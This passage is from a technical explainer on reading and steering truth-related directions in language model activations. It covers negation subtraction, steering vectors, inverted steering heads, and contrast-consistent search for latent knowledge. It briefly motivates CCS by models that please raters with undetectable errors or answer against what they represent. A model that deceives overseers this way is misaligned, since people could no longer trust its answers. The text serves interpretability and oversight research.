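These failures might only mean that the model hadn't worked out the answer. It has to judge the statement in one pass, without writing down intermediate results, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether it could answer these questions. But the 0.82 shows that the activations contained some information about whether the counts were right, so missing information can't fully explain the 0.57. Some of that information must lie along a different direction. The harder statements are also longer, and length alone could affect the probes.

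One of the arithmetic results is good evidence for a general truth direction. The probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 across affirmative statements about cities, negated ones and ones joined by "and". Even if it was perfect on the other two kinds, its AUROC on negated statements must have been at least about 0.88. Sums contain no "not" and no city that might be associated with a country, so it's hard to see how training on them could teach a probe to handle either.

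### Asking the model to judge

Most of these experiments present statements alone, with no sign that the model should check them. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes at the end of the prompt. For simple statements about cities, the new directions were nearly at right angles to the old ones. The old probes also did much worse on the new prompts in some layers but not all.

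The wording of the question made little difference. Several versions, such as one asking for "TRUE or FALSE", gave closely aligned directions, and ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon hardly changed the direction. But when the researchers kept the question and left out the word "Answer", the direction was close to the one for statements on their own, so the question alone isn't enough to cause the change.

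A likely reason is that the model has to produce a verdict after "Answer:", so a probe there may partly detect the word the model is about to write. Two control prompts partly support this. Both still end in "Answer:" but replace the question with either "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." The directions also moved away from the original with these prompts, but less than they did with a request to judge.

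Asking for a verdict also made the directions for different tasks more alike in the Llama models. The average AUROC of the one-operation arithmetic probe on statements about cities rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and that of the two-operation probe, which had transferred only weakly, rose to 0.96. The control prompts didn't have this effect. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in transfer from the counting tasks to simple statements.

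### Could $t_G$ be a mixture too?

The affirmative direction $t_A$ looked like a general truth direction until someone tried it on negated statements. $t_G$ could have the same problem with some other property. Suppose that a property $q$ interacts with truth in the same way as polarity does:

$$a\approx\mu+\tau\,t+\tau p\,t_P+\tau q\,t_Q$$

If $q$ is 1 for every statement in the training data, the fit can't separate $t$ from $t_Q$ and returns $t+t_Q$ as $t_G$. On text where $q$ is −1, the real direction is $t-t_Q$, and a probe along $t_G$ fails if $t_Q$ is as long as $t$ or longer. Bürger and colleagues fitted $t_G$ on short English statements without any context, so $q$ could be the language, the length or the presence of a question.

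Bürger and colleagues' tests rule out some of these possibilities. If $q$ were the language and $t_Q$ were long, the German statements should have produced a third major direction, but they didn't. The results on "and" and "or" statements and on the role-played answers are also evidence against a strong dependence on the form of the sentence. Bürger and colleagues accept that a wider range of statements could reveal more structure, which might differ between models.

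A request for a verdict is a stronger candidate for $q$. If $t$ and $t_Q$ were at right angles and equally long, $t+t_Q$ and $t-t_Q$ would also be at right angles, which is close to what Poulis and colleagues found. A probe for one kind of prompt would then be useless on the other, but their probes failed sharply only in some layers. The angle between the directions therefore makes the change look bigger than it is.

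### The exclusive-or objection

We have a general reason to worry about mixtures of this kind. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two properties is true when exactly one of them holds. If we write each property as 1 when it holds and −1 when it doesn't, their XOR is minus their product. The vector $t_P$ in the term $\tau p\,t_P$ is therefore a direction for the XOR of truth and negation, up to sign.

A linear probe can't compute an XOR from separate directions for the two properties, for the same reason that it can't compute truth from association and polarity. It can read an XOR only if the model represents that XOR along its own direction. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reported that linear probes could read XORs of many pairs of properties, including pairs whose XOR seems useless to the model. If models represent the XOR of truth with many other properties,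 each of these XORs is a possible $t_Q$, and a probe would need training data that varies in all of those properties.

In practice, probes generalise better than this argument predicts. One reply in the discussion of the post is that basic properties have a stronger effect on activations than their XORs, so a probe mostly picks up the basic property. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives an example from a small artificial network. Probes can detect both a property and its XOR with another property, but the XOR probe needs weights about 2.4 times as large overall, by the published figures. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either would tend to favour the basic property.

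Another commenter suggests that the XORs are side effects. If the same attention heads help to compute two properties, the model will represent one of them slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, and a probe can exploit the difference. Some of the XORs may also be less readable than they seem. A commenter who tried a similar experiment on another model got over 90% accuracy for each property but at most 75% for the XOR. A probe can reach 75% without any XOR by detecting whether at least one property holds, which gives the right answer in three of the four cases.

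Neither reply fits $t_P$. It explains nearly four times as much truth-related variance as $t_G$ at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, so it is neither weak nor an accident. Association is more plausibly the basic property, and truth the XOR of association and negation, since a model can learn that Paris goes with France from text without negation. A commenter on the post similarly suggests that an XOR with "not" might be exactly what a model needs to represent the word's effect.

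There is some causal evidence, from a different task, that models use a combination like this. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) studies prompts that give a model one statement and ask whether a second is true, false or unknown. It hypothesizes that the model checks whether both statements describe the same event and, if they do, whether their polarities match. A match in polarity is an XOR of the two negations, again up to its sign. The study located parts of the activation for each check and intervened on them. Changing both together produced the predicted answers more reliably than changing either alone, and the part for polarity generalized to other ways of expressing negation.

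The experiments used simple English sentences about events, and a statement counted as true if it agreed with the first statement, not with the world. When both statements describe the same event, the second is therefore true exactly when its polarity matches the first's. The study's controls show that the polarity part doesn't just detect "not" or copy the answer's label, but they can't fully rule out that it represents the verdict the model is about to give.

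## What is left when a negated or opposite prompt is subtracted?

We can use the two truth directions to predict what remains after subtracting the activation for "The city of Paris is not in France" from the activation for "The city of Paris is in France". Bürger and colleagues use their formula to find the directions, not to predict such differences, so this prediction extends their work. No one seems to have tested it directly.

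### Subtracting a negation

Let $\mu_+$ be the average activation of the affirmative statements on a topic, and $\mu_-$ the average of the negated ones. Take an affirmative statement with truth $\tau$, which is again 1 or −1. Its negation has the opposite truth and the opposite polarity. The $t_G$ term depends only on truth, so its sign changes. The $t_P$ term depends on truth times polarity, so its two sign changes cancel:

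$$a_{\text{aff}}\approx\mu_++\tau\,t_G+\tau\,t_P$$

$$a_{\text{neg}}\approx\mu_--\tau\,t_G+\tau\,t_P$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$a_{\text{aff}}-a_{\text{neg}}\approx(\mu_+-\mu_-)+2\tau\,t_G$$

and adding them gives

$$a_{\text{aff}}+a_{\text{neg}}\approx(\mu_++\mu_-)+2\tau\,t_P$$

The first part of the difference, $\mu_+-\mu_-$, is an offset that is the same for every pair on a topic. It contains everything that "not" changes about a sentence regardless of whether the sentence is true, such as the presence of the word, the extra token and the rarer phrasing. The second part is $2t_G$ if the affirmative statement is true and $-2t_G$ if it is false.

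So the difference does contain a truth signal, along the direction $t_G$, which negation doesn't reverse. The other direction, $t_P$, probably represents whether Paris and France go together, which is the same in both sentences, so the subtraction cancels $t_P$. This is a drawback in early layers, where $t_P$ can be much longer than $t_G$, because the subtraction then removes the stronger signal.

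Subtraction removes the topic only to the extent that "not" has the same effect on every topic. The formula averages each topic separately, so the offset can differ between cities and Spanish words. But it has no term for individual statements, which vary a lot. Bürger and colleagues report that their two main truth dimensions account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Much of the other 90% should cancel because both members of a pair share it, but any effect of "not" specific to Paris would remain as noise.

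### An example with four numbers

Suppose that an activation has only four numbers: the content that all the sentences share, the polarity, and the positions along $t_G$ and $t_P$.

| Statement | Truth | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | (10, 0.5, 1, 1) |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | false | (10, −0.5, −1, 1) |
| *Difference* | | (0, 1, 2, 0) |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | false | (10, 0.5, −1, −1) |
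| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | true | (10, −0.5, 1, −1) |
| *Difference* | | (0, 1, −2, 0) |

Each statement has a cosine of 99.75/102.25, or about 0.976, with its negation. The subtraction removes the 10 that makes the cosine so high, and with it everything about Paris. It leaves an offset of 1 and a truth signal of 2 or −2.

The two difference vectors have a cosine of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, so they point neither the same way nor exactly opposite ways. If the offset has length $o$, $t_G$ has length $g$, and the two are at right angles, the cosine between the difference for a true statement and the difference for a false one is

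$$\frac{o^2-4g^2}{o^2+4g^2}$$

If $t_G$ were a tenth as long as in the example, the cosine would be about 0.92. Someone comparing the two differences would then conclude that subtraction leaves little besides "not", but the sign of the third number would still separate true from false perfectly.

### Separating truth from the offset

We can't tell from a single difference, (0, 1, 2, 0), how much is offset and how much is truth, but we can with many pairs. In the example, the two differences average to (0, 1, 0, 0), which is the offset. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, −2, 0).

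We get the same result by centring each half of the pairs separately, which means subtracting the affirmative average from the affirmative statements and the negated average from the negated ones:

$$(a_{\text{aff}}-\mu_+)-(a_{\text{neg}}-\mu_-)\approx2\tau\,t_G$$

Centring all the statements on one shared average doesn't help, because subtracting the same vector from both members of a pair leaves their difference unchanged.

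The method also needs a mixture of pairs, some with a true affirmative statement and some with a false one. If a proportion $q$ of the affirmative statements are true, the average difference is the offset plus $2(2q-1)t_G$. At $q=0.5$ the truth part cancels, so subtracting the average removes only the offset. At $q=1$ the average is the offset plus $2t_G$, and subtracting it also removes the truth signal. This mistake is easy to make because the natural way to build such a dataset is to list facts and negate each one.

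Using the uncorrected difference as a truth direction may or may not work. Projecting the four statements in the example onto (0, 1, 2, 0) gives 2.5 and 1.5 for the true ones and −1.5 and −2.5 for the false ones, which is a perfect ranking. Now suppose that the polarity numbers are 2 and −2 instead of 0.5 and −0.5. The difference for the France pair becomes (0, 4, 2, 0), and the scores are as follows:

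| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | 10 |
| Affirmative, false | 6 |
| Negated, true | −6 |
| Negated, false | −10 |

The ranking is still correct within each polarity, but "Paris is in Japan" now scores above "Paris is not in Japan", and the AUROC over all four statements falls to 0.75. In general, false affirmative statements outrank true negated ones when the offset is longer than $2t_G$.

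After centring both halves, we still can't tell which end of the line corresponds to "true". The corrected differences form two groups, at 2 and −2, and swapping the labels "true" and "false" would give the same two groups. In a noise-free example, one pair with a known answer is enough to show which group is which, but real activations would need more than one.

Choosing the cut-off between true and false is a further problem when we classify statements one at a time. Bürger and colleagues found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs along $t_G$. Their detector therefore also measures each statement's position along a polarity direction, which they find by training a classifier to tell affirmative statements from negated ones. In a dataset about cities, $t_G$ ranked every true statement above every false one, but the detector still misclassified about 200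 statements, all of them false, because its cut-off came from other topics. Pairs avoid some of this trouble because subtraction cancels whatever a topic adds equally to both members, and the cut-off for a properly centred difference is zero.

A question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" is neither true nor false, so subtracting it from its negated version should leave only the offset, with its sign reversed. Yoon and colleagues got their negation signal in roughly this way, and removing that signal from Gemma 3 12B often restored the original answer. The offset in that model therefore includes some of what makes "not" change the answer.

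### Subtracting an opposite statement

The result is different if we replace "France" with "Japan" instead of adding "not". Both sentences are then affirmative, so neither truth direction cancels:

$$a_1-a_2\approx c+(\tau_1-\tau_2)(t_G+t_P)$$

Here $c$ is the difference in content between the two sentences. For the France and Japan pair, $\tau_1-\tau_2$ is 2, so the truth part is $2(t_G+t_P)$. Averaging over many cities and countries can remove most of $c$, but it leaves the affirmative truth direction $t_A$, along which false negated statements may score higher than true ones. Subtracting a false affirmative statement is therefore not interchangeable with subtracting a negation, even when the negation is also false.

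If both statements are false, $\tau_1-\tau_2$ is zero and no truth signal remains. For example, "the soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" are both false when the soup is lukewarm.

Number comparisons are more convenient opposites because, when two numbers differ, exactly one of "larger than" and "smaller than" is true. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false comparisons separate along $t_G$ but not $t_P$, so the difference is $c+2\tau\,t_G$, where $c$ is now the effect of swapping "larger" for "smaller" instead of the offset. A feature that encodes which number is larger would also cancel, because both sentences contain the same numbers. Such a feature may be why the truth directions for "larger" and "smaller" were opposite in Llama 2 13B. If so, comparing the two sentences should avoid that reversal.

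### "Great" and "terrible"

Researchers who subtract opposite words usually want the difference in content, not truth. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) used a template to build short film reviews with either two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated". They recorded the activations over the adjectives, sorted them into two groups by closeness without using labels, and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

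This direction was built from just 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, but it also tracked sentiment in ordinary web text. In GPT-2 Small, it agreed with GPT-4 on the sentiment of over 90% of the words in the most extreme 0.1% at either end. Most words in the middle were neutral, so the direction appears to be meaningful mainly at its two ends.

The difference between "great" and "terrible" gives a direction that might only identify which list a word came from. Negation can test this. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you.", the activations over "fail" and "doubt" were on the negative side of the direction in GPT-2's first layers and moved to the positive side in later ones, while "like" moved the other way. The sign flipped in 26 of 27 such examples. A direction that only identified the words would have given each word the same score in every layer.

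Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. They took a positive and a negative review, swapped only the part of the activation along the direction, and counted how often the model's preferred answer changed. The table gives the best result over all layers of Pythia-1.4b, for new template reviews and for phrases from real reviews:

| How the direction was found | Template reviews | Real reviews |
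|---|---|---|
| Optimised to change the answer | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference between the two groups | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The simple difference has some effect, but on real reviews it changed the answer less than a third as often as the optimised direction. In the larger Pythia-2.8b, all three methods produced very similar directions. If the same is true of Pythia-1.4b, a small error in the direction greatly changes its effect.

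Sentiment may need more than one direction. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) treats positive and negative sentiment as a region with several dimensions, one of which is the average difference, and reports that this controls Gemma 2 models better than adding a vector does. But when Tigges and colleagues optimised more than one dimension, the proportion of changed answers on real reviews fell from 53.5% with one dimension to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three. The extra dimensions had probably adapted to the template.

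The result also depends on where in the text the difference is taken. In Pythia-2.8b, neutralising the sentiment direction at every token cut accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%, and neutralising it at the commas alone cut accuracy to 82%. Some of the sentiment was evidently stored at punctuation, much as a statement's truth is stored at the full stop, so a difference taken only at the adjective would miss it.

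### Honest and dishonest instructions

The prompts in a pair can also give the model different instructions. In representation engineering, an approach that Andy Zou and colleagues set out in 2023, researchers look for directions for concepts such as honesty. One way is to tell the model to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in the other.

If the same statement follows both instructions, its truth and polarity are the same both times, so the terms for $t_G$ and $t_P$ cancel. The difference contains the effect of the instructions, plus any change they cause in how the model processes the statement. An "honesty direction" found this way might represent a request to deceive or a dishonest character, and it might not rank true statements above false ones. If the model writes its own answers instead, the honest ones will mostly be true and the dishonest ones mostly false. The difference will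 then also include truth and anything else that distinguishes the answers, such as their length.

Contrastive activation addition averages the differences over many pairs. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, give its formula as

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i^+)-h(x_i^-)\right]$$

where $x_i^+$ shows the behaviour, $x_i^-$ doesn't, and $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer. To steer the model, researchers add $\alpha v$ to its activations while it runs, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. In the multiple-choice version, both texts contain the same question and differ in the letter of the answer. If the letter that matches the behaviour were always "A", then $v$ would include the difference between the letters "A" and "B". Using each letter equally often removes it.

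Averaging many pairs is necessary because the two prompts in any single pair also differ in their particular words and meanings. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes this point about a related gradient-based method, and scales each pair's contribution to the same magnitude so that no pair dominates. But averaging doesn't remove a difference that all the pairs share. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common differences of this kind. If every dishonest prompt is two words longer than its honest partner, the average difference will include the effect of those two words, however many pairs there are.

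*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared seven types of prompt on 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. Different types produced clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but these steered about equally well, so we can't call any one of them the direction for that behaviour.

Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. This similarity helps predict how reliable steering will be, but it doesn't identify what the pairs have in common. An offset like the one from "not" would also make the differences point in similar directions.

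### Does reversing the direction reverse the behaviour?

If a direction runs from one end of a concept to the other, subtracting it from the activations should have the opposite effect to adding it. For very small changes this is guaranteed. Let $f$ be some measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Then

$$f(h+\alpha v)\approx f(h)+\alpha\,(g\cdot v)+\tfrac12\alpha^2\,v^\top Hv$$

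where $g$ is the gradient, which gives the slope of $f$ in each direction, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Changing the sign of $\alpha$ reverses the middle term but not the last one. The effects of adding and subtracting $v$ are therefore opposite when $\alpha$ is small and can differ in size, or even have the same sign, when it is large. The formula doesn't guarantee that $g\cdot v$ is positive. The direction may run from "absent" to "present" in the activations and still reduce the behaviour when we add it.

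Reversing a direction gives the intended opposite only if the researchers subtracted that opposite to get the direction. For example, the reverse of "happy minus sad" is "sad minus happy". Jeong subtracted neutral stories instead, and the resulting vectors for happy and sad had a positive cosine, so pushing against "happy" also pushes slightly against "sad".

Jeong tested a reversal in nine small models by subtracting the vector for "calm". In every model, the activations moved away from calm along that vector, but this is weak evidence because subtracting a vector has that effect almost by definition. The chat version of Gemma-3 1B produced the made-up word "hostous", which looks like a form of "hostile". A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 texts, but those texts cover all the steering tests, not just the reversal. In GPT-2, adding "calm" to angry text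 cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and raised that of joy from 0.001 to 0.527. Joy isn't the same as calm, although the classifier covered only seven emotions.

Reversing a steering direction can also reverse its side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that steering a small Gemma 2 model in some directions improved its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Steering in the reverse direction removed the improvement or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the model.

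Steering towards a concept and steering away from it can require very different strengths. In *RAPTOR* (2026), researchers chose the strength in each layer so that a probe would rate the concept as almost certainly present or almost certainly absent. Median strengths were between 3.6 and 12.4, but some settings needed up to 249, and very large values were more common for steering away. This could partly be because activations that start with a high score for the concept must be moved further to remove it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also cites earlier work in which models were easier to steer towards one end of a dimension than the other.

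### Directions that work backwards

Even without a reversal, steering sometimes moves the behaviour the wrong way on some inputs. Daniel Tan and colleagues found such inputs in 2024, but later accounts of their result differ. Azizi and colleagues put the share of these inputs at 30% to 50%, while *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) puts it at 3% to 50%, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

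Azizi and colleagues tested three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. They report that on three of the four tasks, contrastive activation addition produced a vector with the wrong sign at most layers. Their main measure is the probability that a reply starts with certain words, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. This measure is narrow because a reply can become more positive without starting with "Great".

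They attribute part of the problem to a few directions with very high curvature, where the $v^\top Hv$ term is large. Only 1% to 5% of a steering vector's squared length lay along these directions, but steering with that part alone moved the model the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. Removing this part improved on ordinary steering in all 25 settings where the models wrote longer replies, even though the resulting vector had a cosine above 0.974 with the original. As with sentiment, a vector can have a high cosine with a better one and still contain a harmful component.

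Torop and colleagues found a more systematic reversal, in which adding a vector that detects a concept well reduces that concept. They tested single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each head, they subtracted the average activation of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. They kept heads whose vector detected the concept with an AUROC of at least 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness, then steered each one at more than 40 strengths in both directions.

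Across all combinations of model and concept, three vectors had the opposite of their intended effect. One of them, for wealth-seeking in Qwen, detected the concept with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking, and subtracting it made them more so.

This matters for a common steering method, inference-time intervention, which steers the heads that best detect a concept and uses the same sign for all of them. When Torop and colleagues used it on Gemma, trying to increase truthfulness left the score unchanged at 0.71, and trying to reduce truthfulness raised it to 0.75. After they flipped the signs of the heads they had identified as inverted, the same two attempts gave scores of 0.82 and 0.65. Flipping signs improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments across the three models, by 0.9% to 138%.

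To decide which signs to flip, Torop and colleagues steered one head and measured how later heads responded. The later heads shifted as if the concept were present when the vector was normal, and as if it were absent when the vector was inverted. The sign of this response, measured before the model had written any of its answer, classified 81% of the vectors correctly. They regard the response as a symptom of the inversion and do not settle what causes the inversion. One possibility is that a head detects a concept and later components counteract it, much as some heads lower the scores of the words they attend to.

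Laubrock cites these results as an indication that the readout of represented information can itself be reversed. A direction whose sign comes from a label can therefore detect a concept correctly but may change the model's behaviour in the wrong direction. It is unclear how often this happens, because Torop and colleagues picked the most strongly inverted vectors for each model and concept. The gains from flipping signs suggest that this reversal is common enough among single heads to undermine a method that ignores it.

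## Can a search over contradictory pairs find what a model knows?

If we centre the two halves of a set of contrast pairs separately, the remaining differences should fall into two groups, one for each truth value, even if no one has labelled the statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used much the same idea to search for what a model knows in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They called their method contrast-consistent search (CCS).

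Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid human labels because people make mistakes. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their errors, and a model trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters can't detect. A probe trained on human labels could likewise learn what people think instead of what the model represents as true. They looked for a property that truth shares with few other features, and chose consistency under negation. If a statement has a 0.9 probability of being true, its negation must have a probability of 0.1.

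### How the search works

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one for each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). Exactly one of them is true, but CCS doesn't use labels showing which. For film reviews, the two answers are "positive" and "negative". Because the texts differ in their answers rather than by an added "not", results about CCS don't automatically apply to pairs like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

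The activations over the last token, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$, should differ in two main ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No", CCS centres each half on its own average, as we did to remove the offset from "not":

$$\tilde\phi(x^+)=\phi(x^+)-\mu^+\qquad\tilde\phi(x^-)=\phi(x^-)-\mu^-$$

A linear probe then turns each centred activation into a number between 0 and 1, which CCS treats as the probability that the text is true:

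$$p(x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde\phi(x)+b)\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

To choose $\theta$ and $b$, CCS minimises the sum of two penalties, or losses, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\left[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. Here are the losses for a few possible pairs of probabilities:

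| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that gives the two answers 0.9 and 0.1 does well, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.8 does badly because it rates both as probably right. CCS needs both the consistency loss and the confidence loss because a probe can minimize either one alone without using its input. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent, and one that always outputs 0 has no confidence loss.

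Both $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", so CCS averages them:

$$\tilde p=\tfrac12\left[p(x^+)+(1-p(x^-))\right]$$

CCS predicts "Yes" if $\tilde p$ is above 0.5. But the pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same loss and give opposite answers, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". When Burns and colleagues evaluated CCS, they scored its predictions both ways and kept the higher accuracy. This uses the correct answers for just one choice per test set, but it means no reported accuracy can be below 50%.

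They also suggest a way to determine the sign without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the group it falls into must be the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. This works only if the model represents the truth of the joined statement in the same way as the truth of its parts.

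CCS has a clear advantage over the probes that failed on negated statements, because its consistency loss would penalise a probe for association. Cats and mammals are closely associated in both texts, so such a probe would give both the same score. Schouten and Bloem (2025) show in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that, without the constant $b$, the probabilities add up to 1 only if $\theta\cdot(\tilde\phi(x^+)+\tilde\phi(x^-))=0$, so the probe has to ignore whatever the two texts have in common.

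### Comparison with asking the model

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models from 2019 to 2021 and ten datasets, which covered review sentiment, text topics, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from nearly every dataset, trained the probe on 60% of them and tested it on the rest. They used about nine wordings of each prompt.

The main comparison was with zero-shot prompting, which gives the model a question with no solved examples and takes the more probable answer. Some models assign a higher probability to one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers calibrated this baseline by shifting its cut-off until each answer came up half the time. The table also includes a simpler method based on principal component analysis (PCA), explained below.

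| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% |
| *Average* | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was 4 points better than zero-shot prompting on average, but the gain falls to just under 2 points without T5. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across wordings, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting.

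An average gain in accuracy doesn't show that CCS can find knowledge missing from a model's answers. To test this, Burns and colleagues put absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have still represented the right answer when it gave the wrong one. The unusual text may have confused the model without leading it to imitate falsehoods, since the effect was similar when the added answers were correct. The result also depended on where they read the activations. In the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer, the added text lowered the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%.

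CCS also transferred between tasks. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset, so it can't just have learned to recognise favourable reviews. But the test was a little easier than it sounds, because the researchers centred the activations separately for each dataset and again chose the sign that gave the higher accuracy.

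### The pairs do most of the work

PCA on the pairs uses neither loss. It takes the differences $\tilde\phi(x^+)-\tilde\phi(x^-)$, finds the direction along which they vary most, and classifies each question by the sign of its difference along that direction. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) credits Scott Emmons with pointing out that this is about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. This implies that most of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and the centring, and that the consistency loss adds little.

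That percentage slightly overstates how close PCA came to CCS, because guessing already gets 50%. CCS scored 21.2 points above that baseline and PCA scored 20.1, or 95% as much. PCA also beat CCS on RoBERTa.

The similarity is less surprising once we write out what PCA maximises. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the positions of the two centred activations along some direction. Each has an average of zero, so

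$$\text{Var}(s^+-s^-)=E[(s^+)^2]+E[(s^-)^2]-2E[s^+s^-]$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the total when $s^+$ and $s^-$ have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Applying PCA to differences between contrast pairs rewards something similar to consistency, although Farquhar and colleagues describe PCA as ignoring the consistency structure entirely.

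Schouten and Bloem tested the two losses separately on Llama-2-7b. On statements about cities, CCS was right 99% of the time with both losses, 98% with only the confidence loss and 70% with only the consistency loss. On film reviews, the figures were 87%, 81% and 60%. The confidence loss, which was added to rule out a trivial solution, was therefore more important than the consistency loss, supposedly the central idea of CCS.

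They found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Activations barely vary along many other directions, so a probe along one of those gives every text a probability near 0.5. Its two probabilities then add up to about 1 for any pair of texts.

However, PCA can't always replace CCS. Schouten and Bloem read activations both at the answer and at the full stop after it. At the answer, PCA and CCS were equally accurate on cities. At the full stop, PCA was right only 51% of the time on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the median CCS probe was right 98% and 93% of the time. The largest difference within the pairs there was evidently something other than truth, and the consistency loss may have helped CCS avoid it. Schouten and Bloem look for directions where the sum of the two activations is small relative to how much the activations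 vary. This method matched CCS on both datasets and doesn't depend on a random starting point.

### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the optimal loss

The case for CCS assumes that few features besides truth satisfy its consistency requirement. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy it.

Let $h(q)$ be any such feature, equal to 1 or 0 for each question $q$. For example, it could be 1 if the question contains the letter "z". Define a probe by

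$$p(x^+)=h(q)\qquad p(x^-)=1-h(q)$$

Its losses are

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\left[h(q)-(1-(1-h(q)))\right]^2=0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{h(q),\,1-h(q)\}^2=0$$

The confidence loss is zero because one of $h(q)$ and $1-h(q)$ is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its averaged prediction is

$$\tilde p=\tfrac12\left[h(q)+1-(1-h(q))\right]=h(q)$$

It answers "Yes" to exactly those questions that contain a "z", and no probe for truth could have a lower loss.

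A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Given any probe and any other way of dividing the questions into yes and no, we can construct a new probe that gives those answers with the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer disagrees with the new division, we replace each of its two probabilities $p$ with $1-p$. The consistency loss is unchanged because the quantity inside the square only changes sign. The confidence loss is also unchanged because the proof uses a corrected version that counts probabilities near 1 as confident too.

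The theorems show that these probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them from a model's activations or that training would find them. Most models probably have no direction that encodes whether a question contains a "z", for example. If CCS finds truth, it must be because truth is more prominent in the activations than other features with the same structure, and that has to be tested.

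### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features to the prompts. They used T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions), and Chinchilla-70B (a Google DeepMind model from 2022). They trained each type of probe from 50 random starting points.

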